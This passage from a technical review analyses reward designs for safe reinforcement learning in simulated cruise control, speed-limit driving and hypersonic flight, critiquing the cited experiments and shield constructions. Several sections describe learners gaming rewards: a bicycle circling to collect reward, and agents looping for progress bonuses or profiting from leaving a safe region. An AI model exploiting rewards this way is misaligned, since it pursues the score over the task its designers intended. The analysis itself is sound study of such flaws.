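More repetitions could have shown, with little extra effort, whether the recovery reward prevents crashes. If it prevents 17% of them, about six independent repetitions at the 50% level would bring the expected difference to two standard errors. Training several policies separately for each algorithm would also show how much the results vary between training runs.

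### Where the crashes may have come from

The JSC crash counts rise roughly in proportion to the disturbance rate. Dividing each count by its disturbance probability gives 60 at the lowest level, 72 at the middle one and 82 at the highest. We would expect this pattern if most crashes came from some 60 to 80 starts where the follower begins so close to the leader that a single early shift causes a crash. Fulton and Platzer don't list the crashing starts, so this is a guess, but it fits a policy that opens the gap almost everywhere and is therefore vulnerable only at the beginning.

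If the guess is right, the recovery reward had little chance to help in this experiment. No action can prevent a crash after a shift that causes one immediately or leaves the follower in an unrecoverable state. The reward could help only when the follower survives the shift with enough room to avoid a crash but might choose the wrong action next. Fulton and Platzer didn't separate the crashes that a better policy could have avoided after the disturbance from those that no policy could have.

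The 50% level is also a strange test of recovery, because the follower has on average only one undisturbed step between disturbances. At 5% it has about nineteen, which is closer to the situation JSCQ is meant for, where the model is mostly accurate and surprises are occasional. At that level the result was 3 crashes against 2.

Fulton and Platzer also report only the number of crashes for JSCQ, not how many drives were steady or fell behind. JSCQ could have avoided 7 crashes just by braking more. A reward for distance from the leader would encourage that, and the missing counts would show whether it happened.

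### Recovery without a measurement

A crash count doesn't distinguish between a follower that returns to the safe region within a second, one that spends a minute with too little room but happens not to crash, and one that drops far behind and never resumes its task. To measure recovery, Fulton and Platzer would have had to track the car after each disturbance. They could have recorded whether it returned to a state where the safety argument applies, how many steps it needed, and how small the safety margin became on the way. These measurements would have been easy to make because the simulation computes the exact gap and speed at every step.

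In the 2018 paper, Fulton and Platzer call their experiments "preliminary but promising" and say that the trends deserve further investigation. That wording fits the evidence better than the later descriptions do. *Safe AI for CPS*, from later the same year, says that the graded monitor was experimentally observed to drive the learner back into known safe states "quickly", but it cites the earlier paper for the refined algorithm and adds no new data. Neither the earlier paper nor the slides contain a recovery time, and Platzer's later report of a "graceful recovery" doesn't include measurements either.

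The tests also covered a narrow range of conditions. The paper describes the disturbance as a sudden shift of fixed size and direction. On a wet road, the learner would instead have to adapt to a lasting change. In 2019, Fulton and Platzer tested cruise control again, this time with an acceleration error that stayed constant throughout each drive. Across 1,000 training episodes, JSC crashed 204 times, while their new method, which uses several models, had no safety violations. These crashes happened during training, so we can't compare the number directly with the 3 to 41 starts of the earlier tests. It does suggest that the low counts of 2018 depended on the kind of disturbance. The 2019 comparison did not include JSCQ, so we don't know whether a recovery reward would have prevented some of the crashes.

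The learner and the car were simple too, and the experiments did not use a real vehicle. Fulton and Platzer chose Q-learning because the problem was small enough for a table, and left more capable algorithms and more complex environments to future work. They also assumed that the learner observes the whole state exactly. A real car estimates the gap from noisy sensors, and the model monitor can register a sensor error as a departure from the model. JSCQ would then start recovering from a disturbance that never happened.

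Fulton later became more sceptical of the approach. In *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2019) write that using the distance between expectation and reality as an objective seems to work well when errors are small and intermittent, but is "not a particularly principled approach". This is consistent with the 2018 results if "work well" means few crashes in total, since JSCQ crashed from only 2 starts at the 5% level. But plain JSC did almost as well there without any recovery reward, and JSCQ gained its advantage only as the disturbance grew.

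Fulton and colleagues also tested a monitor-based penalty in FOSSIL, an algorithm that finds safety-relevant objects in images and blocks unsafe actions. When they penalised the learner for proposing actions that the monitor rejected, its overall performance fell and it did not learn to avoid unsafe states. Unlike a recovery reward, this penalty applies before the action, while the model may still be accurate. Still, the result shows that basing rewards on a monitor's output can make a learner worse. When a system's predictions fail, Fulton and colleagues recommend that it instead identify the cause, build a corrected model and derive a new verified controller from it.

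## Vehicle speed control, 2023: turning a verified model into a graded reward

Fulton and Platzer gave no formula for the number in their recovery reward. Qian and Mitsch published one for a related purpose at the NASA Formal Methods symposium in May 2023. They converted a ModelPlex monitor into an arithmetic formula and used it to train a simulated car that has to obey changing speed limits. They started from the controller monitor, so the formula is used to grade an action before the car carries it out, whereas the recovery reward in JSCQ was probably based on what happened afterwards.

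The safety part of Qian and Mitsch's reward depends only on the state and the chosen acceleration. The rest, which rewards brisk and smooth driving, also depends on how the car responds.

### From a formula to a score

A ModelPlex formula consists of comparisons joined by "and", "or" and "not". Qian and Mitsch replace each piece with arithmetic:

- A comparison scores its margin. At 20 m/s under a limit of 22.2 m/s, "speed is at most the limit" scores 2.2.
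- "And" takes the lowest score of its parts.
- "Or" takes the highest.
- "Not" reverses the sign.

The minimum and maximum come from earlier work on temporal logic, and *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* uses the same two rules. Qian and Mitsch add a special rule for equations. An equation such as "acceleration equals −3" can hold in only one way, so its score is at most 0. Under the ordinary minimum, a condition like "brake fully, and little room is left" could never score above 0, and the learner would see no change when the second part changed. Their rule therefore ignores an equation that holds and scores the rest of the condition. If the equation fails, the score is minus the size of the error, regardless of the rest.

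Their lemma guarantees that a formula is true if its score is positive and false if its score is negative. A score of 0 is inconclusive because x ≥ 0 and x > 0 both score x, but only the first is true when x is 0. A corollary removes this ambiguity for formulas without "not" whose comparisons are all ≥ or =, or all > or ≠. The first kind is true exactly when the score is at least 0, and the second kind is true exactly when the score is positive.

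The lemma doesn't cover the size of a score, so −4 need not be twice as bad as −2, or worse at all. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* proves the stronger result that, in its own monitors, the reward register always holds exactly the value the logic assigns to the formula. But that value is useful only if the scoring rule measures something the designer cares about.

### Metres against metres per second squared

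Qian and Mitsch adapted their model from a train protection system. The model's controller may choose its acceleration while there is enough room to slow down for the next speed limit, and must brake fully when there isn't.

Let v be the speed, v_des the desired speed, a the proposed acceleration, g the distance to the next limit and d the speed allowed there. The vehicle can accelerate at up to A and brake at up to B, and it makes a decision every ε seconds. The monitor accepts the action if at least one of these three lines is true:

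$$\begin{aligned}
1.\quad & 0\le v\le v_{des},\quad -B\le a\le A,\quad g>S\\
2.\quad & 0\le v_{des}\le v,\quad -B\le a\le 0,\quad g>S\\
3.\quad & 0\le v,\quad a=-B,\quad g\le S
\end{aligned}$$

The required distance is

$$S=\frac{v^2-d^2}{2B}+\left(\frac{A}{B}+1\right)\left(\frac{A\varepsilon^2}{2}+v\varepsilon\right)$$

The first term is the distance needed to brake from v to d, and the second allows for one interval of full acceleration first.

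In the experiment, A and B are both 3 m/s² and ε is 0.1 s. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s in a zone with a limit of 22.2 m/s (80 km/h) and approaching a limit of 11.1 m/s (40 km/h). Braking takes 46.1 m and the allowance for one more interval adds 4.0 m, so S is about 50.2 m. Suppose also that the proposed acceleration is 1 m/s².

| Line of the monitor | Score with 60 m left | Score with 45 m left |
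|---|---|---|
| 1. At or below the desired speed | 2 (acceleration limit) | −5.2 (room) |
| 2. At or above the desired speed | −2.2 (speed) | −5.2 (room) |
| 3. Full braking | −4 (braking) | −4 (braking) |
| Whole monitor (highest) | 2 | −4 |

With 60 m left, the margins in line 1 are 2.2 m/s below the desired speed, 2 m/s² below the acceleration limit and 9.8 m of spare room. The score is 2, the smallest of these numbers, which comes from the acceleration limit. With 45 m left, the car has 5.2 m too little room, but the score is −4 because the proposed acceleration is 4 m/s² away from full braking.

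The minimum and maximum compare metres with metres per second and metres per second squared, treating one of each as equal. If the designer recorded the room in kilometres and left the other units alone, the shortfall would become −0.005. Line 1 would then determine the result, and the penalty would shrink from 4 to 0.005 for the same behaviour. The formula would still be false, as the lemma guarantees, but the penalty would have little effect on a learner. Qian and Mitsch name this mixing of units as one of the main difficulties of their approach.

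The scores of other actions show what a learner would take from them:

| Proposed acceleration | Score with 60 m left | Score with 45 m left |
|---|---|---|
| +3 m/s² | 0 | −5.2 |
| +1 m/s² | 2 | −4 |
| 0 | 2.2 | −3 |
| −2 m/s² | 1 | −1 |
| −3 m/s² | 0 | +5.2 |

When the car is short of room, the ranking is sensible because every step towards full braking improves the score. With enough room, the score favours holding the speed because it is far from both acceleration limits. Full acceleration and full braking each score 0 there, and the monitor accepts both. At exactly S metres, accelerating at 1 m/s² also scores 0, but the monitor rejects it because lines 1 and 2 require strictly more room than S. The lemma is inconclusive in these cases.

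The +5.2 for full braking is harder to defend as a measure of safety. Since the equation in line 3 holds, the score comes from the rest of the line, which tests whether the car is short of room, so the score rises as the situation gets worse. With 20 m left, full braking scores +20, although the car will enter the 40 km/h zone at about 60 km/h. Even with 45 m left, it will arrive slightly too fast, at 11.4 m/s (41 km/h). A positive score means only that the verified controller would have made the same choice, which may not be enough to slow the car in time.

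### Penalties for violations only

The first reward design, which Qian and Mitsch call the logical constraint reward, uses the score only when the monitor rejects the action:

$$R=\begin{cases}R_G & \text{if the monitor accepts the action}\\ R_G+R_S & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

R_G is the reward for driving well and R_S is the safety score. Qian and Mitsch discard positive safety scores because they are largest deep inside the safe region, where they would encourage needless caution. In the example with 60 m left, a positive score would reward the car for not speeding up. Discarding positive scores also removes the strange bonus for full braking when it is too late.

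In the experiment, Qian and Mitsch subtract a further 1 point from the score, intending the penalty for a violation to exceed the largest driving penalty. Taken literally, their formula for the experiment subtracts this point at every step, but the definition above limits it to violations. Whether 1 point is enough depends on how the simulator scales its other terms. *LongiControl* (Dohmen, Liessner and colleagues, 2021), the source of the simulator, defines the penalty for jerk as the change in acceleration divided by the time step. As printed, this gives a penalty of 10 points for a change of 1 m/s² within 0.1 s, so braking sharply to avoid a violation could incur a larger penalty than the violation in that step. The code may scale this term down.

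### Rescaling the penalty

In the second design, a scaling function stretches or compresses the score. It has to keep 0 at 0 and preserve the sign so that the lemma still holds. One of Qian and Mitsch's examples cubes negative scores, which turns −4 into −64 but also turns −0.5 into −0.125, so slight violations are penalized less. Which violations count as slight depends on the units. If a car is 0.5 m/s (1.8 km/h) too fast, cubing changes the score from −0.5 to −0.125 in m/s, but from −1.8 to −5.8 in km/h.

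Another example replaces a positive score with its reciprocal to encourage driving close to the limit, so a margin of 2 gives a reward of 0.5 and a margin of 0.1 gives 10. The reward has no upper bound near the boundary, where a small error causes a violation. A third example gives the highest reward at a chosen distance from the boundary, such as when drivers should stay 10 km/h below the limit.

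Designers can also rescale one part of the monitor without changing the others. Qian and Mitsch rescale the speed part to punish speeding more and slowness less. If the car is less than 1 m/s over the limit, they take the cube root of the excess, and above that they cube it. An excess of 0.5 becomes 0.79, and 1.8 becomes 5.8.

The maximum in the monitor can cancel the effect of this rescaling. If the car is driving at 24 m/s where the limit is 22.2, has plenty of room and proposes to accelerate at 1 m/s², line 1 scores −1.8 for the excess speed. Line 2 scores −1 because it forbids accelerating but doesn't restrict speed, and line 3 scores −4. The total is the highest of these scores, −1. Rescaling lowers line 1 to −5.8, but the total is still −1. As long as there is room, the penalty for accelerating above the limit cannot exceed the acceleration, so it stays below 3 points however fast the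 car is going.

The other half of the rescaling, which softens the penalty for slowness, doesn't affect this monitor, because whenever the car is below the limit, line 1 scores at least as high as line 2, where the softened value appears. The paper also swaps the arguments of the two functions in one sentence. If the code has the same swap, the rescaling reduced the penalty for speeding.

### Shaping with a potential

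Extra rewards can change what a program learns to do. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) describe a 1998 case in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards a goal but did not penalize it for riding away, so it rode in circles near the start and collected the reward on every lap.

The third design uses a known remedy. The designer assigns each state a number Φ, called its potential, and adds the change in potential to the reward:

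$$F(s,a,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Here s is the old state, s′ is the new one and γ is the discount factor. A bicycle that earns points by approaching the goal now loses them when it turns away. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proved that adding F leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged for any potential the designer picks, and that no other kind of added reward does this in every environment.

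The reason is that the added rewards cancel. Over a long drive that starts in state s₀, their discounted sum is

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)]+\gamma\,[\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)]+\dots=-\Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential except the first cancels, because it is added once and subtracted once. The starting state is the same for every policy, so all policies gain or lose the same amount and their ranking doesn't change. Klassen notes that this also holds for suboptimal policies.

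The theorem holds when the environment has finitely many states, the potential depends only on the state, and the learner discounts its rewards by the same γ that appears in F. If γ is 1, there must also be a final state that every policy eventually reaches, where rewards stop and the potential is 0.

This guarantee also means that shaping can't make the optimal policy safer. In the earlier example, a driver earns 5 points by crossing a line early and loses 3 for the violation. If the states behind the line have a potential of 100 and the states beyond it have 0, with no discounting, the driver loses another 100 points by crossing. A driver who stays behind the line loses the same 100 when the episode ends, because the final state has a potential of 0, so crossing is still 2 points better. A designer who wants a safer optimal policy has to change the original reward.

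Shaping can still change how the learner reaches its policy. Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with potential-based rewards makes the same updates as one whose initial Q-values already include the potential. A good potential therefore gives the learner a head start, which may well make it safer when it has had little training.

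Balakrishnan, Jakšić and colleagues (2023), in *Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Spatiotemporal Tasks using Symbolic Automata*, keep the two jobs apart. Their original reward pays a fixed amount for completing the task, so maximising it means maximising the probability of success. The potential, which measures the remaining distance to the goal, only speeds up the search. In a 6 × 6 grid with a deadline, their shaped learner reached a success probability of 1 sooner than the three alternatives they tested. (Even here the cancellation is incomplete, since an episode that runs out of time ends in a state whose potential isn't 0.)

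### Does the safety potential meet the conditions?

Qian and Mitsch use the monitor's score, which depends on both a state and an action, as the potential. A state's potential is the score of the action that led to it. They add q_t − q_{t−1} to the reward, where q_t is the score of the action at step t, and use a discount of 1 in the shaping term.

The score's dependence on actions is harmless. The learner's state includes the car's position, speed and latest acceleration, which together determine its previous position and speed. On a fixed track, position also determines the speed limits, so the score of the last action is a function of the current state. On random routes, the state no longer includes the old speed limit once the car enters a new zone, but the scores would still cancel in the sum because each is added once and subtracted once.

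The discount is a real problem. Qian and Mitsch say they took their training settings from Dohmen and colleagues, apart from the learning rate, and those settings discount rewards by 0.99 per step. With a learner's discount of γ and a shaping discount of 1, the added rewards for a long drive come to

$$\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,(q_t-q_{t-1})=-q_{-1}+(1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t q_t$$

The first term is a constant, but the second depends on the policy. With γ = 0.99, the learner in effect receives 1% of the monitor's score at every step, so the theorem doesn't apply. This amount is small but not negligible, since a score of −4 lowers the reward by 0.04, and driving 1 m/s below a limit of 22.2 m/s lowers it by about 0.045. The leftover 1% could make the optimal policy slightly safer, which proper shaping could not do. It also brings back the positive scores that the first design rightly discards,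 including the reward for braking too late.

The theorem wouldn't apply even if the task were treated as undiscounted. Every policy would have to reach the end of the track, and Dohmen and colleagues report that the car doesn't move at the start of training. A time limit would fix that, but the last score would still have to count as 0, and Qian and Mitsch don't mention setting it to 0. The infinite number of speeds and positions is a smaller problem, because the cancellation works the same way as long as the scores are bounded.

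Qian and Mitsch say that the safety rewards replace the simulator's penalty for speeding, so the original reward they shaped contains only the terms for speed, energy and jerk. Dohmen and colleagues trained a car on the speed term alone, and it broke the limits because the term penalized driving 5 km/h too fast the same as driving 5 km/h too slow. If the theorem did apply, shaping would leave the optimal policy unchanged, and the car would still have no reason to avoid speeding.

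### Training on a track with four speed limits

The track has a limit of 50 km/h for the first 250 m, then 80 km/h until 500 m, 40 km/h until 750 m and 50 km/h after that. The car can detect the next two limit changes up to 150 m ahead. Slowing from 80 to 40 km/h takes about 62 m at full braking, so it always has enough warning.

The baseline is the simulator's own reward, which subtracts points for deviating from the speed limit, for using energy and for jerking, plus a flat 1 point for each step above the limit. Dohmen and colleagues had already found that a car trained with this yes-or-no penalty obeys the limits after enough practice. A graded penalty therefore could not improve compliance much, but it could still have helped the car learn faster.

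Qian and Mitsch connected the monitor to the track in two ways. Configuration 1 gives it the next speed limit and the distance to it, so the car has to slow down before the new zone begins. Configuration 2 gives it the current limit and the distance to the end of the current zone, so the car only has to meet the limit by the time it leaves the zone. They chose this unusual rule to show that the formal model influences what the car learns.

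The researchers trained all the cars with soft actor-critic, an algorithm in which one neural network chooses actions while others estimate how good those actions are. An epoch is one round of training.

| Reward | Configuration | Learning rate | Epochs to converge | Reported behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator's own | none | 0.0001 | 3,000 | drove closest to the limits |
| Penalty on violation | 1 | 0.00001 | 1,250 | some cars obeyed, others broke a lower limit ahead |
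| Penalty on violation | 2 | 0.00001 | 1,750 | no violation of the monitor |
| Rescaled penalty | 2 | 0.00001 | 3,000 | violated the monitor on entering the 40 km/h zone |
| Potential-based | 2 | 0.00001 | 2,250 | no violation of the monitor |

Qian and Mitsch conclude that the penalty on violation and the potential-based reward made training converge faster. The comparison can't establish this, because the baseline used a learning rate ten times as high. A higher rate often speeds up training but can also make it unstable, so it's hard to say whether the difference helped or hurt the baseline. Each learner also converged on its own reward scale. The baseline car scored highest on the simulator's reward, so the others may have settled sooner on slower driving. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found only marginal gains in convergence speed from potential-based shaping on a simulated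 humanoid robot. The main advantage was less sensitivity to how strongly the designers weighted the rewards, which would be useful for a score that mixes units.

The safety results deserve similar caution. Qian and Mitsch list the number and size of speed-limit violations among their measures, but they describe them only in words. "No violation of the monitor" is also a weak result in configuration 2, because the monitor would allow a car that enters the 40 km/h zone at 20 m/s to hold that speed, nearly twice the posted limit, for almost 200 m. The car has 250 m until the zone ends and needs 50.2 m to slow down.

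Configuration 1 checks the right limit in advance, but it can let a car keep speeding after it enters a slower zone. In the train model, the desired speed is only a preference, and the enforced limit lies at a fixed point ahead. A train that passed this point too fast would have to keep braking fully. In the experiment, the point jumps to the next limit as soon as the car crosses it, and the new current limit becomes the desired speed. Line 2 of the monitor then accepts any action that doesn't speed the car up. A car that enters the 40 km/h zone at 54 km/h could hold that speed through most of the zone without a safety penalty, whereas the simulator's own reward would have subtracted 1 point per step.

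This may be why some of the configuration 1 cars broke the limit where it dropped. Qian and Mitsch instead suggest that the penalty was too small, and recommend rescaling it. But rescaling preserves the sign, so it can't penalise an action that the monitor accepts. The car with the rescaled penalty was the one that violated the configuration 2 monitor. It reached 80 km/h near the end of the 80 km/h zone and was still too fast in the next one. The rescaling affects so few scores that this behaviour may have another cause, such as positive scores that the first design discards. Qian and Mitsch don't say whether the rescaled version discards them too.

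### No test of recovery

The experiment tests whether a car stays within limits while the physics matches the verified model, but not whether it recovers after the physics has departed from that model. The simulator moves the car at constant acceleration during each step, as the model assumes, and Qian and Mitsch added no disturbances.

Their score would also be a poor guide if the physics changed. Suppose the brakes deliver only 2 m/s² instead of 3. The car at 20 m/s brakes fully with 60 m left, which would be ample with the original brakes, but it enters the 40 km/h zone at 12.6 m/s, or 46 km/h. The score depends on the acceleration the car chose, and the verified controller always permits full braking in this situation. The learner therefore receives no safety penalty at any step, whereas a flat penalty for speeding would at least apply when the car broke the limit.

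The score can help guide a car back from an unsafe state when the model is still right. For the car with 45 m left, for example, the penalty shrank steadily as the car moved towards full braking. Training episodes continued after a violation, so Qian and Mitsch could have measured how long each car took to get back under the limit, but they report no such times.

### Checking the trained network

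*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) adds a check after training. It uses the controller monitor as a specification, and a verification tool checks whether the trained network's choice satisfies the monitor for every possible input. Most such tools handle only linear conditions, but monitors often contain products and squares (the required distance S contains v²), so the method extends existing tools to cover these. If the network passes, the safety proof applies to it for an unlimited time, provided the physical model is accurate. The reward therefore only has to produce a network that is likely to pass.

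In a later proposal, Mitsch combines these steps but runs no new experiment. If the check fails, it returns the regions of inputs where the network chooses badly, and engineers can retrain the network there or use the monitor as a shield. Mitsch describes a negative score as a sign that the action will inevitably lead to a violation unless a safe fallback replaces it, which is slightly too strong for the speed-limit monitor. With 49 m left, accelerating at 1 m/s² scores −1.2, but a tenth of a second later the car still has 47.0 m left and needs only 46.8 m to brake. The score is negative because the monitor allows for the strongest possible acceleration, regardless of the car's actual acceleration.

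Mitsch also suggests comparing the monitor with the learner's estimates of how good its actions are. A disagreement could mean that the learner is too optimistic or that the verified model is too cautious, and telling these apart is an open problem. Designers still write the driving part of the reward by hand, and for this part Mitsch proposes using proofs that a system can reach its goal. Such a proof may contain a function that measures progress, and a learner could earn points for progressing faster than the proof requires.

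## Hypersonic flight, 2026: a separate reward outside the safe region

Qian and Mitsch graded a car's actions with one formula wherever the car was. Rastgoftar (2026), in *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight*, uses two formulas, one for holding an aircraft near its cruise conditions and another for bringing it back when it has strayed. The aircraft is a simulated hypersonic vehicle, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound, and the learner is a Q-table. The paper states every main weight in the second formula, the recovery reward, so we can calculate what it encourages. We could not do this for JSCQ because Fulton and Platzer described it in words.

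### The box and the hard limits

The vehicle's state is its altitude, speed, mass and flight-path angle, which is the angle between its direction of travel and the horizontal. At each step the learner picks one of 20 commands, each combining one of five angles of attack (how far the nose points above the direction of travel) with one of four throttle settings. The cruise condition is level flight at 35,000 m and 2,500 m/s, or about Mach 8. The safety box contains every state within 8,000 m, 800 m/s and 5° of the cruise condition. Rastgoftar allows the vehicle to leave the box and treats this as a condition to recover from.

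A second set of limits concerns physical failure. These limits cap airflow pressure, airframe load and heating rate, and keep the Mach number between 4 and 15. Breaking any of them ends the run. A shield, not the reward, enforces them by removing every command that would break a limit or lead to a state with no acceptable command left. The shield follows the same rule inside and outside the box, so only the reward changes at the boundary.

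The choice of formula depends only on the current state, whereas JSCQ's switch depended on how the car had reached its state. The Q-table therefore needs no extra entries for the choice.

Inside the box, the learner loses points for its squared deviation from cruise. At the edge, it loses 2.56 points per step for an altitude error of 8,000 m and the same for a speed error of 800 m/s. For an angle error of 5°, it loses only 0.0003 points if the angle is in radians, as Rastgoftar defines it, or 1 point if the code uses degrees. With either unit, the learner loses at most about 6 points per step inside the box.

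### The reward outside the box

The outside reward depends on a normalised distance from the cruise condition:

$$d=\sqrt{\left(\frac{\text{altitude error}}{8000\text{ m}}\right)^2+\left(\frac{\text{speed error}}{800\text{ m/s}}\right)^2+\left(\frac{\text{angle error}}{5^\circ}\right)^2}$$

A vehicle at the right speed and angle but 12,800 m too high has a distance of 1.6. If d is the distance before a step and d′ the distance after it, the step earns

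$$R=-50-25\,d+150\,\max(0,\,d-d')-10\,[\,d'>d\,]$$

The last bracket is 1 if the distance has grown and 0 otherwise. The four terms have separate jobs:

- The learner loses 50 points for every step that starts outside the box.
- It loses 25 points per unit of distance, so being far away costs more than being close.
- It gains 150 points per unit of progress towards cruise.
- It loses 10 points if it moves away, by whatever amount.

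Rastgoftar also deducts a little for control effort and for changing the command. When the command moves one notch, these deductions total at most about a tenth of a point, so the examples here ignore them.

| Distance before and after | Outside | Distance | Progress | Moving away | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 → 1.5 | −50 | −40 | +15 | 0 | −75 |
| 1.6 → 1.6 | −50 | −40 | 0 | 0 | −90 |
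| 1.6 → 1.7 | −50 | −40 | 0 | −10 | −100 |

The ranking is right, but even the step towards safety scores −75. The strongest incentive comes from the difference in reward across the boundary. A vehicle hovering just above the box loses about 76 points per step, while one hovering just below the ceiling loses 2 to 3.

This gap matters for any reward that switches at a boundary. If the worst score inside the boundary were lower than the best score outside, a learner doing badly at its task could gain by leaving. JSCQ may have had this weakness. A car that lost 5 points per step for driving inefficiently, but only 2 for departing slightly from the model, would have had a reason to stay off-model.

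### Could leaving and returning be profitable?

The progress term rewards the learner for moving closer but doesn't subtract the same amount when it moves away. The reward that sent the simulated bicycle in circles had the same flaw. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) prove that a bonus of this form earns points on every closed loop along which the distance changes. They tested such a bonus in 20 training runs on two small grid mazes, where reaching the goal was worth at most 1 point. No run learned the task. The trained agents went in circles until time ran out and collected about 11 bonus points per episode. When they rewarded the same distance through potential-based shaping, which subtracts points for moving away, 17 of 20 runs learned to reach the goal at least some of the time.

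*ViStep-RL* (2026), on training agents that work from images, proves more generally that a progress reward gives no net reward for loops only if it equals the change in some single function of progress. Rastgoftar's progress term does not meet this condition, so whether an agent gains reward by looping depends on the other terms.

For a step that starts outside the box to score above zero, the progress bonus has to exceed the two standing charges:

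$$150\,(d-d')>50+25\,d$$

Every state outside the box has a distance greater than 1, so the distance must fall by more than 0.5 in one step to earn a positive reward. That equals a change of 4,000 m in altitude, 400 m/s in speed or 2.5° in flight-path angle. At 2,500 m/s on a 5° slope, the vehicle needs 18 seconds to change its altitude by 4,000 m. Gaining 400 m/s at full thrust takes about 27 seconds, even without drag. Turning its path upwards by 2.5° takes 5 to 6 seconds if lift is three times the weight. Rastgoftar doesn't state how long a time step is, but a step outside the box can earn a positive reward only if it lasts several seconds.

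A short trip across the boundary confirms this. The starting point of a step determines which formula applies, so the step out of the box still receives the mild inside reward. Suppose the vehicle climbs from 0.95 to 1.05 half-widths above cruise altitude and then returns. It loses 2.8 points on the step out and 61.3 on the step back. It would have lost only 4.6 points in total by staying at 0.95 for both steps, so the trip is almost 60 points worse.

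The bonus has a small flaw, which is that a vehicle already outside can score slightly better by wobbling than by holding still. Hovering at a distance of 1.5 for two steps loses 175 points, while moving out to 1.6 and back loses 97.5 + 75 = 172.5. In general, a wobble scores better if it is larger than 0.08 units, or 0.4° of flight-path angle, because the flat penalty of 10 points is then too small to cancel the bonus. This would matter only if the learner could find no way inwards, because a vehicle that can fly towards the box scores better by doing so.

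### Distance to the centre of the box

The formula measures distance from the cruise condition at the centre of the box, but the reward switches at the walls. Because the box has corners, a state inside it can be farther from the centre than a state outside it. The next table gives each error as a fraction of the box's half-width, and the score for one step without movement.

| Altitude, speed and angle errors | Position | Distance to centre | Score |
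|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5, 0, 0 | 4,000 m outside | 1.50 | −87.5 |
| 1.01, 0.95, 0.95 | 80 m outside | 1.68 | −92.0 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | inside | 1.71 | about −5 |

The vehicle 80 m from safety scores worse than the one 4,000 m away. The vehicle in the last row is inside the safe region, although its distance is the greatest of the three.

The progress reward can also penalise a step that reaches safety. Suppose the second vehicle descends to an altitude error of 0.99, which puts it inside the box, while its speed error grows from 0.95 to 0.99. Its distance to the centre rises from 1.68 to 1.69, so the step earns no progress bonus and loses 10 points for moving away, for a total of −102. The learner can still discover that the step was good, because the following steps are penalised much less, but the immediate reward discourages it. Measuring the distance to the nearest point of the box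 would remove this problem. The centre is still a reasonable target, because the vehicle should end up at cruise and one that stops just inside the box is easily pushed out again.

### Why the shield is necessary

The reward contains no penalty for breaking a hard limit, so a learner that only maximizes the sum of rewards can score higher by breaking one than by returning to the box. For example, a vehicle that starts at a distance of 1.6 and gets 0.1 closer with each step reaches the edge of the box in six steps and loses 412.5 points on the way. If it could instead break a hard limit on the first step, it would lose 100 points for that step and the run would end.

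To prevent this without a shield, the designer would have to set the crash penalty above 312.5 points in this example, and higher still for longer recoveries. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) derives how large such a penalty must be, and finds that the minimum can rise when the reward is negative in states from which failure is still avoidable, as it is when a recovery reward is made of penalties. Rastgoftar avoids the calculation by using a shield to remove the dangerous commands, so the soundness of the whole design depends on the shield.

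Rastgoftar builds the shield before training, in five stages:

1. Divide the state space into about 10,000 cells, and choose one representative state for each.
2. Simulate every command for one time step from each representative state.
3. Delete the commands that break a hard limit or lead to a deleted cell.
4. Delete every cell that has no commands left.
5. Repeat the last two stages until nothing changes.

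Each remaining cell's representative state has a command that leads to another remaining cell. This establishes hard safety only for the discretised model, although Rastgoftar concludes that it holds at all times. The real vehicle can be anywhere in a cell, and nobody has checked the commands from points other than the representative state. If the grid had ten divisions per variable and covered altitudes from 20 to 60 km, each cell would be 4 km tall. Around cruise altitude, air density nearly halves from the bottom of such a cell to the top. Airflow pressure and heating depend on density, so a command that is safe in the middle of the cell could break a limit near the bottom.

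Short time steps create another problem. If a vehicle climbs at 218 m/s, a one-second simulated step from the middle of a 4 km cell ends in the same cell. The cell then counts as its own safe successor, even if the vehicle would climb out of it a few seconds later into a state with no safe command. When describing the simulation, Rastgoftar gives a stricter test that deletes cells that can't reach a goal region through safe commands. This test differs from the formal definition and would catch the problem, because a cell that leads only to itself never reaches the goal.

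### One displayed recovery

The published evidence is a single simulated flight. It starts with the flight-path angle outside the box and the altitude and speed inside. The trained policy brings the angle back towards zero, and the altitude and speed then settle near their cruise values. The vehicle breaks no hard limit and, once inside the box, stays there for the rest of the flight.

So the combined system can recover from at least one starting condition. The flight doesn't show how much the recovery reward contributed, because Rastgoftar gives no comparison with a learner trained without it. The obvious comparison is a learner trained with the inside reward everywhere. That reward also favours returning to cruise, since it penalises altitude and speed errors of any size. It hardly penalises the angle if the angle is in radians, but a vehicle that keeps climbing or descending soon builds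 up an altitude error, so the learner might learn to level off anyway. It would probably learn this sooner with the outside reward, which a second training run could have tested.

Rastgoftar also says the shield keeps the vehicle in the box. The shield can't be responsible, because it allows the vehicle to leave. If the learner has picked up a habit of staying, the habit comes from the reward.

The training method may limit how much the learner practises recovery. Each episode starts where the last one ended, except after a hard violation, when the simulation returns the vehicle to a state inside the box. A poor learner gets plenty of practice outside the box, but once it flies well, nearly every episode will start and end inside, and it will rarely see the states from which it may later have to recover. Testing from many starting points would reveal such gaps, but the study reports no success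 rate or recovery times.

The study uses the same exact flight model to build the shield and to train and test the policy, with no gusts or errors in the aerodynamic tables. The vehicle leaves the safety box but always behaves as the model predicts. In the cruise-control experiment, recovery was necessary because the model was wrong, and this study does not test that case.

### Monitors with a permanent penalty

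*Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (November 2025) treats violations in the opposite way. Its monitors turn rules about a whole run into rewards at every step, and once the learner breaks a safety rule, the reward stays at a fixed penalty until the run ends. In the paper's example, a self-driving car that runs a red light should not be able to recover a good score afterwards.

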